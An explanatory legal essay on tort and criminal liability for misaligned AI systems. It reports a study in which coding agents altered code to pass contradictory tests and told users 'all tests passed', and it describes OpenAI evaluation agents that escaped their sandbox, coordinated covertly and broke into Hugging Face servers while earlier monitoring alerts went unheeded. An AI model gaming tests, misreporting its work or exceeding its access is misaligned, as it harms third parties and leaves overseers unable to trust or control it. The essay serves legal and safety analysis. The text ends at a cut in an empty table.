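# Liability Law for AI Systems Whose Values Are Not Fully Aligned

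## What is liability, and what does it mean for an AI system to be misaligned?

Liability is the legal responsibility of a person or company for harm, which usually means paying compensation to whoever suffered it. The rules were developed for people and the things they own, make and sell. They are hard to apply to AI systems, which can now carry out long tasks by themselves, because nobody can yet guarantee that these systems will pursue the aims their makers intended. An AI agent (an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps without someone approving each one) may reach its goal in a way that nobody designed or asked for. If it harms someone in the process, a court must either hold a person or company liable or leave the victim to bear the loss.

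The parties that could be liable are usually the developer, which trains the model; the deployer, which puts it into service; and the user, who gives it tasks. One company can be all three.

### Alignment, misuse and malfunction

Alignment is how closely an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend and what the law and other people may fairly expect. A misaligned system pursues aims, or uses means, that the people responsible for it did not intend. "Aims" here means the results the system's behaviour tends toward, and doesn't imply that the system has an inner life.

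Coding agents give an everyday example. A programmer hands the agent a small job and automatic tests that check whether the code works. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) built 20 such jobs, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For instance, a function for recognising palindromes was supposed to ignore case and punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and said the job would count as accepted once all the tests passed. No honest solution could meet all of these requirements, so the right course was to report the conflict.

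Five of the seven models cheated at least some of the time. The other two, both Claude models from Anthropic, never cheated and reported the conflict in 238 of 240 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts, each time by changing its own code to fit the faulty test, and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash did the same in all 120. A typical report to the user stated that all tests passed, which was true but misleading. In 97% of the five models' 467 cheating episodes, the model's reasoning text recognised the conflict, but only 30% of the final reports explained it clearly.

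Engineers call it reward hacking when a system raises its measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In one serious case in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to improve their scores.

The label is harder to apply because the cheating stopped completely, in all 280 attempts, when Ozer and Nti added an instruction that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test. The models had been able to comply all along, but they had resolved an unclear instruction in favour of the score. A developer's lawyer would blame the drafting of the instruction, and the user's lawyer would answer that two other models had read the same instruction properly.

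Misalignment differs from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the system to do harm, and from malfunction, in which the system fails to perform, as when it misreads an image or drops a digit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes cases by intent and knowledge. In misuse, the user wants the harm but the developer does not. A misaligned system takes actions that it "knows" the developer did not intend, whereas a system that makes a mistake does not know that its output will lead to harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts cases by who bears primary responsibility, though it notes that many real cases mix several causes or fit no category.

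These distinctions are much easier to draw in advance than after an accident. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The robot may have mistaken the child for rubbish, which would be a malfunction, or it may have calculated that the home would stay cleaner if the child could not dirty it, which would be misalignment. The injury is the same in both cases, and nobody knows which of the two caused it.

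Misuse can be just as hard to identify. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a user who tells a model to make money, and the model then hacks into bank accounts. The bank's records would look the same if the user had asked for the hacking. Only the instruction distinguishes the two cases, and the user may not have kept it. Asking the model what it would normally do doesn't help much either. Ozer and Nti gave GPT-5.6 Sol 200 hypothetical dilemmas, and it never chose the shortcut, but it then cheated in 86% of the coding tasks.

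Whether harm is classed as misuse of an AI system or as the system's autonomous action can determine whether the developer has to pay for it. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers whose statements guide courts without binding them, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce compared the developer of a misused AI system to the maker of a knife used in a crime. The criminal's own decision usually breaks the chain of causation, so the developer is not liable unless the system was obviously dangerous and lacked safeguards, or the developer failed to prevent misuse that it should have prevented. For harm that a system causes by acting autonomously, the Taskforce thought it "highly likely" that the developer or deployer would be liable, unless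 acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to describe incidents as misuse, which victims have good reason to dispute.

### What liability is for, and what a claimant must prove

Most of the relevant law is tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. A successful claim shifts the cost of an injury from the person who suffered it to the party held responsible. The prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to take care beforehand, which is the main reason van der Merwe and colleagues value tort law. A judgment is also a public finding that the defendant wronged the claimant. A legal measure can serve one of these three purposes without serving another. For example, a public fund could compensate victims without making any developer more careful, and a fine paid to the state could deter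 developers but leave the victim with nothing.

The usual claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. To win a negligence suit against the robot's manufacturer, the infant's parents have to prove five things.

**Duty.** The manufacturer must have owed the child a duty of care. For physical injury, this is rarely hard to establish in the United States, where everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably endanger. A duty is harder to establish for firms further up the supply chain. The Law Commission leaves open whether a firm that only prepared the training data for a medical AI system owes a duty to the patient.

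A manufacturer breaches its duty of care if it is less careful than a reasonable manufacturer would be. To decide this, judges and juries look at safety statutes, industry standards and expert evidence. In the Law Commission's example, the manufacturer tested the robot rigorously and met every applicable standard, so the claim may well fail on this point.

**Factual cause.** The parents need only show that the child would more likely than not have been unhurt if the breach had not occurred. But if nobody can explain why the robot did what it did, they will struggle to show that better testing would have stopped it.

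Harm is **foreseeable** if a reasonable person in the manufacturer's position would have expected harm of that kind. But in English law even a very small risk can count as foreseeable, and nobody needs to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. For example, people can foresee that a robot sharing a room with an infant might hurt the infant without knowing how the robot works internally. The Law Commission sees a difficulty here, because if everyone knows that AI systems do unexpected things, perhaps every harm they cause is foreseeable.

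**Damage** requires an actual injury or loss, such as a broken bone or an emptied bank account. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that harm to an election or to the quality of public information doesn't fit this requirement well.

### Other kinds of liability

Strict liability holds defendants responsible for harm they cause, whether or not they took care. In the United States, it covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. It could conceivably come to cover the development of very capable AI systems, though courts are slow to add new activities.

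Product liability holds a manufacturer or seller responsible for harm caused by a defective product. In many US states, some parts of it are close to negligence, although lawyers often call it strict liability. Whether it covers an AI system depends on what counts as a product. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom's no-fault regime typically covers AI only inside a tangible product, which excludes pure software and most stand-alone AI services. The regime would cover the household robot but probably not a chatbot.

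Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong, as an employer does for an employee. English law does not apply it to the acts of an AI agent, even one that does an employee's work, because the wrongdoer must be a person. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that an AI tool is not a person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses an AI tool carelessly.

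Criminal liability exists to punish, and the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Most offences also require mens rea, a particular state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. A company has no mind to examine, so courts generally rely on attribution, which here means treating the acts or knowledge of a human in the company as the company's own. The Law Commission describes a company whose AI system writes to investors unsupervised and has learned that false statements win more business. No employee reads the messages, so none knows they are false. Prosecutors would have to show that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, which may be difficult. If they cannot show this, there is no crime, even though investors were deceived.

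All these rules rest on the fact that an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. Some scholars would change that for future systems. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that wherever the law had ruled on the matter, it classed AI systems as objects, as it does dogs. When a dog bites, its owner pays, and few people find this unfair, since owners know that dogs bite and how to prevent it. An AI system's conduct likewise has to be traced to a human being or a company, but they may have had much less idea of how it would behave.

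### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that tracing responsibility to a person would sometimes fail. He starts from the idea that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. The person who lights it is responsible if it burns the house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode.

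A learning machine upsets this arrangement. Experience shapes its behaviour, in some cases while it is in service, and the programmer cannot inspect a neural network to see what it has learned. Some machines learn by trial and error, so errors are part of the design. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great expense. He also imagines a robot dog that discovers it can save battery power by galloping, and runs into a child. The dog is an early example of misalignment, because it found a means to its goal that nobody intended. The manufacturer could not have predicted either event, and the owner did nothing unusual. Society could either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, a growing class of harms for which it would be unjust to blame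 anyone.

The main reply is that people chose to build the machine and to run it. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, compare these people to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control during the seizure, but he knew one was possible, could weigh that risk against his wish to drive, and drove anyway. They argue that people who take a risk are responsible for the results if they knew about the risk or ought to have known.

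This seems right, but it depends on foresight, and Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. They also treat the user, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, as the most obvious culprit. This is less convincing, because the driver with epilepsy knows his own condition, while a passenger knows far less about the car's software than the company that trained it.

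Matthias thought responsibility required a good deal of foresight. He dismissed statistical knowledge as insufficient, because the fact that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance does not rule out error. Negligence requires less foresight, since it is enough that harm of the same general kind was foreseeable, even if nobody predicted the particular failure. Every published experiment in which agents cheat makes it harder for a developer to argue that such harm was unforeseeable. The remaining legal gap is narrower than the one Matthias described. It arises when a developer took all reasonable care, harm still occurred and no strict liability rule applies, so the victim bears the loss. As the Law Commission observes, that already happens without AI, and the issue is whether the result is acceptable given the purpose of liability.

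Lauwaert and Oimann think that even a real responsibility gap need not be a moral disaster, since engineers can repair the fault and a community can honour the dead without punishing anybody. However, they are writing about blame, and these responses do not pay for an injured child's treatment.

Compensation may not require blame. Does liability then need alignment to succeed, or can a court order payment without learning what the system was aiming at? If a claim does depend on cause or intent, what happens when nobody can explain the system's conduct or say whether anyone intended it? And since the defendant will usually be a company, how can courts hold it liable when its own decisions are nearly as hard to understand as the system's?

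## What have courts been asked to decide about harm that no one at the company ordered?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone at OpenAI telling them to, and the company took about a week to find out. A non-profit group and the state of California have since sued. Courts are also dealing with many suits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves or others, again without anyone at the companies ordering it. Most of these claims are still unproven. Judges have made a few rulings about chatbots, mostly at an early stage, and apparently none about an agent that attacked a third party.

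### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, some of which may be impossible. The company ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products because it wanted to know what the models were capable of. It meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Of the problems they discussed with each other, 93% were among those 198.

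OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. They found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). By then the agents could already produce the right answers without solving the problems. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make the answers look honest. But OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

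The agents in Ozer and Nti's coding experiment also put the score before the task, but they harmed nobody outside the test. In this case, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 10 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, which on 20 July connected the agents to the attack. OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

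OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, investigators discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. Those leading the response did not yet understand the message board's significance.

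OpenAI calls the attack unintended and warns that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It has also published findings that would help anyone suing it for negligence. After the attack, it found that the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT could reduce how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in the same test by more than a hundredfold. It also said its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. These findings suggest that available precautions would have prevented the harm, although OpenAI could reply that it improved the monitoring with hindsight.

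OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in its technical report, published the same day, it wrote "could have". The difference may matter in court because "should have" comes close to conceding a lack of care.

The evidence also includes the agents' own reasoning. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but that the goal was still a solution. Others called the activity unethical and refused to take part. Such records have already appeared in a complaint, though their reliability is a separate problem.

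### The lawsuits over the attack

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST accuses them of violating California's computer-crime statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. The statute forbids "knowingly and without permission" accessing a computer system or causing access to it. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant" (harmful code).

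Knowledge is likely to be the most contested point, since OpenAI learned of the attack only afterwards. LASST alleges both that the agents themselves knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

LASST's more basic difficulty is that it was not hacked. The computer-crime statute lets the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data sue for damages. LASST is neither, so it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats any unlawful business practice as unfair competition. A private claimant under that law must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack.

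This may be enough for LASST to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue if it spent staff time responding to a practice that threatened its mission, as long as that time was not spent on the lawsuit itself. OpenAI can argue that briefing people about AI incidents is the ordinary work of a group like LASST. If a judge agrees, the case will end without a ruling on who is liable for what an AI agent does.

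Private claimants cannot get damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and LASST is not asking for any. It wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, hopes this would push the whole industry to change how it develops AI. But OpenAI did not know about the July attack while it was happening, so the order would not have covered it unless the agents' knowledge, or wilful blindness among the staff, counted as knowing. The order might do more in future, now that OpenAI has seen what its agents can do.

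OpenAI accepts that the incident was serious but calls the suit "completely without merit". There appears to be no ruling in the case yet.

Hugging Face would be a much stronger claimant. It owns the computers, suffered the loss, and has three years to sue under the computer-crime statute. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead publicly asked OpenAI for records of the agents' activity and $100 million in computing power for cyber defence. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* called a lawsuit unlikely because the two companies had spent the previous two weeks praising each other. Companies that depend on one another often settle disputes privately, which may suit both sides but gives other victims no precedent.

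The state has no such business ties. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own suit. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations and endangering state and private computer systems. The state also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the July attack, according to *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026). If the state can prove that figure, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. However, the strength of this evidence depends heavily on what counts as losing control, since an agent that opens a forbidden file is much weaker evidence than one that breaks into another company.

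### California's bar on blaming the AI

LASST relies heavily on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which the legislature passed as Assembly Bill 316. The section took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, such a defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Counsel Stack's *Cal. Civil Code* (2026) reproduces the definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. That includes chatbots and AI agents.

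At least one company has tried something close to this defence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline denied liability after its chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. California's statute would bar a company from raising that argument.

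A defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence under the statute, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". If Hugging Face sued for negligence, OpenAI could argue that some of the damage would have happened anyway, or that nobody could have expected an attack of this kind. It could also blame the people who left Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, or Hugging Face itself for the flaws in its software. It could not assign a share of the fault to the agents, because they are not legal persons or entities.

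The foreseeability exception will cause trouble. Suppose OpenAI says that its agents devised the attack by themselves, in a way no engineer could have predicted. The statute forbids OpenAI from using this claim as an excuse, but seems to allow it as evidence that the harm was unforeseeable. A judge could tell the jury to consider the claim only when deciding whether the harm was foreseeable, but jurors may find that hard to do. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

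LASST reads the statute more broadly, arguing that OpenAI developed and deployed the AI that caused the harm and "is thus responsible". But the text only removes a defence. It does not make everything an AI system does the company's act, and the claimant must still prove every element of the claim. Under the computer-crime statute, one element is that the defendant acted knowingly. When OpenAI denies that it knew, it is disputing an element LASST must prove, not raising a defence.

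LASST could reply that this interpretation leaves the statute with almost no effect. Californians were already liable for harm caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted when it analysed the bill. If blaming the AI never worked as a defence, banning it would have changed little, and courts usually assume that a statute has some effect. Still, legislatures sometimes pass laws to settle a doubt. The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, seems to have been mainly concerned with a different problem, since her *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) mentions children whom AI had "coaxed" into self-harm or suicide.

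### *Garcia* and the chatbot cases

The most important American ruling so far concerns one of those children. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, federal judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025 to dismiss most of the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so the ruling does not establish that the chatbot caused the boy's death or that its design was defective.

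One issue was whether Character.AI is a product. American courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after using a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable. Product liability law covers physical defects in a book, such as a faulty binding, but not the information in it. Chatbot companies say their systems likewise provide words and ideas. The families reply that a company designs, tests and markets a chatbot like any other consumer good, and that their complaint is about the design.

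Judge Conway held that Character.AI was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not insofar as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app. A chatbot's habit of flattering and agreeing with a distressed user is harder to classify, because it results from training but appears only in the chatbot's words. Much of what people mean by misalignment in a chatbot is hard to classify for the same reason.

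The defendants also invoked the First Amendment. Courts have dismissed suits that blamed songs or games for a suicide, and Character Technologies argued that its users had a similar right to receive a chatbot's output. Judge Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because she thought the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. They could have raised the argument again with more evidence, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will hear the case and no appeals court will review the ruling.

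The largest group of cases is now in California. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* case summary lists their claims as strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn, wrongful death, and unfair competition. Later complaints are similar, though Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds a claim for negligent undertaking, which applies when someone takes on a protective task and performs it carelessly.

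OpenAI responded to the Raines in November 2025. It denied causing Adam's death and blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, saying he had broken the terms of use and worked around its safety measures. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family says ChatGPT's behavior resulted from its design. A jury may well ask whether a distressed teenager is misusing a chatbot by confiding in it, since that is one of the most predictable things a teenager might do.

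In February 2026 the San Francisco court began handling several such suits together as coordination proceeding 5431, according to Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families. Coordination lets one judge manage the common issues, but each family must still prove its own case. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. There do not seem to be any reported rulings on whether OpenAI is liable in these cases.

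In other suits, a user harmed someone else. One woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, alleging that a warning to the police could have prevented it. These cases are closer to ordinary misuse because a person chose to commit the crime, and the claimants must persuade a court that the company should have foreseen it.

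### Section 230 and the German ruling

American internet companies have another defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that prohibits treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why a social network is usually not liable for its users' posts. Character Technologies did not use this defence in its motion to dismiss, but OpenAI raised it in its answer to the Raines.

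An AI company can argue that its model builds every answer from other people's writing in response to a user's prompt. On this argument, the model resembles a search engine, which courts have protected even when it displays extracts from other sites. But the law's protection does not extend to anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, and a chatbot composes new sentences that no third party wrote. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated content might not be protected for this reason, though his remark is not binding. Claimants seem to have the better argument when the chatbot composed the harmful words itself, but the company's position is stronger when the chatbot accurately repeats something from a website.

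In June 2026 a German court ruled that Google is legally responsible for the content of its AI summaries, the short texts its search engine generates in reply to a query. The decision does not bind American judges, and German law has nothing as broad as Section 230. But it suggests how courts may come to distinguish showing people a link from writing them an answer.

Even without Section 230, a false answer does not always lead to liability. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had wrongly told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial because the journalist had not believed the answer, the company had warned users about errors, and the host could not show that OpenAI had been negligent or that he had suffered any loss. The judge did not accept that releasing a system known to make mistakes was negligent in itself. This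 reasoning should be less persuasive for AI agents, though their developers will want to use it. The owner of a server hacked by an agent has not read any warning, and the harm does not depend on the owner believing something false.

For the same reason, the speech defences that dominate the chatbot cases would do little to help OpenAI in a suit over Hugging Face. Breaking into a server is conduct, even if an AI agent does it by generating text, and the claimant would not be complaining about anything OpenAI published.

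### The states' claims about safety

State attorneys general have avoided many of these problems by suing over what OpenAI says about ChatGPT's safety. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing what the company tells parents about ChatGPT. Among other things, the state wants a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October 2026, also alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, Tech Policy Press reported.

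A claim of deception concerns what the company told the public. People wrote and approved those statements, and a court can compare them with what the company knew at the time. The court does not have to decide what the chatbot was aiming at or whether the chatbot caused a particular death. This makes deception claims easier to prove than many product liability claims. But a company could comply by making more modest promises without changing the system. A deception claim would also do little for Hugging Face, which was not harmed by believing an advertisement.

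On 28 September, Florida went further and sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. A court that granted this would be acting much like a regulator and would need substantial evidence before trial to justify the order. So far these are all requests and allegations, and OpenAI disputes that its products are unsafe.

### What no court has decided

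No court appears to have decided whether a developer must compensate a stranger whom its AI agent harmed while pursuing a goal nobody gave it. Section 1714.46 also seems to be untested, so nobody knows how far defendants can reuse the defence it forbids as evidence about foreseeability. Judge Conway's views on chatbots as products and as speech come from a single trial court, and other judges may disagree.

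Part of the reason is that the cases are new. The strongest claims also tend not to reach judgment, because a grieving family may reasonably prefer a settlement to years of appeals, and a company like Hugging Face may prefer to stay on good terms with OpenAI. California's attorney general has less reason to settle quietly and can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without showing that the state lost money or property. His suit may therefore be the first to produce a ruling on what a developer owes when it loses control of its agents.

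## Can liability rules work without knowing whether the AI system is aligned?

If Hugging Face could sue OpenAI under a rule of strict liability, it would have to prove that OpenAI's agents broke into its servers and that the break-in caused it a loss. It would not have to prove why the agents did it, whether better monitoring would have stopped them, or what anyone at OpenAI knew. This makes strict liability attractive for systems whose aims nobody can verify. The law already holds people liable on similar terms for harm done by animals, employees and explosives, though none of these comparisons fits AI exactly.

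### Animals

In England and Wales, the Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species liable for the damage it does, however carefully it was confined. The main exceptions are for victims who were wholly at fault, accepted the risk or were trespassing. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and fully grown animals are likely to do severe damage unless restrained. Tigers meet this test, but dogs and horses do not. The keeper of a dog or horse is strictly liable only if the keeper knew of a characteristic that made the harm likely, or likely to be severe, and that characteristic is unusual in the species or appears only in particular circumstances.

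*Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003) shows that a court can hold an animal's owners liable without knowing much about the animal's mental state. Three horses broke out of their field at night and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car and badly injured the driver. Something had terrified the horses, but nobody found out what. The owners had not been negligent about the fence. The House of Lords still held them liable, by three votes to two, because horses bolt like this only when badly frightened, and the owners knew that frightened horses can bolt.

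American law is similar. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an unofficial but influential summary of that law, owners are strictly liable for physical harm done by their wild animals. They are also strictly liable for physical harm done by any other animal they own if they knew or had reason to know that it had dangerous tendencies abnormal for its kind.

A court therefore never has to ask why a tiger attacked. But the rule requires someone to have already decided that tigers in general are dangerous, and people have had thousands of years to learn this. They have had much less time to learn about any particular AI model, and models vary a great deal, as Ozer and Nti's coding experiment showed. If judges treated an AI system like a dog, the victim would have to show that the defendant knew about its dangerous tendencies, so the court would again have to consider whether the system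 was aligned.

The animal rules also place liability on the keeper, usually the owner or possessor, and not on the breeder. By analogy, the company running an AI agent would pay for the harm the agent causes. The developer would pay only if it was also running the agent, as OpenAI was in July.

### Employees

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a Coast Guard ship was being repaired in a drydock when a drunken sailor returning to it turned some wheels on the drydock wall, which flooded the drydock and partly sank it. Nobody had ordered this, and it did not benefit the Coast Guard, but the court held the government liable because damage by sailors going to and from the ship was a foreseeable risk of keeping a crew there.

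Many courts pay more attention to whose purposes the employee was serving. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an employee had posted the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta.

If the law treated misaligned AI systems like employees, it would protect victims least when a system had strayed furthest from its task. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School gives an example in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a party, and along the way it starts an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds him. If a human employee did this, the employer would probably not be liable, because the fraud had nothing to do with the job.

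Vicarious liability also requires the employee to have done something wrong, and it is often unclear what carelessness by an AI system would mean. Some scholars would compare the system's error rate with that of human professionals. Ramakrishnan replies that if nearly all doctors come to rely on the same diagnostic model, its error rate will be the profession's, and the model could never count as negligent. He also imagines a user who tells one of a company's chatbots that she is suicidal and a week later asks a different one about tall buildings nearby. The second chatbot had no access to the first conversation, so its answer may not have been careless. He argues that the important question is whether the company should have made sure that the warning was passed on.

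### Explosives and other abnormally dangerous activities

Some activities are dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* gives the example of blasting with dynamite, where debris can land in unexpected places despite every precaution. Under the *Restatement*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Anyone who carries out such an activity is strictly liable for the kind of harm that makes it dangerous.

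This is the closest of the three comparisons, because it concerns the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions. However, courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. Gun makers are not strictly liable for shootings, and a developer that sells access to a model could argue that it is in the same position. The requirement that the activity be uncommon may also become harder to meet as more companies build powerful models. The *Restatement* rule also covers only physical harm, so it would not help someone whose savings an AI agent had stolen.

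Another difficulty is that strict liability covers only the kinds of harm that make an activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), vibrations from blasting more than two miles away frightened mother mink on a farm, and they killed their kittens. The court refused to apply strict liability because this was not the kind of harm that makes blasting dangerous. People know roughly what those harms are for blasting, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose AI model, so the parties would argue about whether a particular failure was one of the dangers that justified the rule.

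### Taking care and deciding whether to act

The economic case for strict liability starts from a weakness in negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose and sank in New York harbour while its attendant was away. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of that precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under this test, omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

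The formula works best when the loss (L) is multiplied by how much the precaution lowers the probability of an accident (P). Suppose an accident involving an AI agent would cost strangers $100 million. Without human oversight, the chance of an accident is 10% a year, so the expected harm is $10 million. Oversight costs $3 million a year and reduces the chance to 4%, which lowers the expected harm to $4 million. Because oversight prevents $6 million of expected harm for $3 million, a company that goes without it is negligent. Juries rarely see the formula. Under California's standard instruction, for example, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done.

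The legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that people choose how much of a risky activity to do, as well as how carefully to do it. A motorist can drive carefully but can also drive less, and even careful driving injures some pedestrians. Under a negligence rule, careful motorists do not pay for those injuries, so they have no financial reason to consider them when deciding whether to make a trip. Strict liability gives them a reason by making them pay even when they drove carefully.

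Suppose now that running the agent is worth $5 million a year to the company. The remaining $4 million of expected harm comes from misalignment that no known precaution can remove.

| Annual figures in $ million | Value to company | Cost of oversight | Expected harm to others | Net result for society | Company's result under negligence | Company's result under strict liability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
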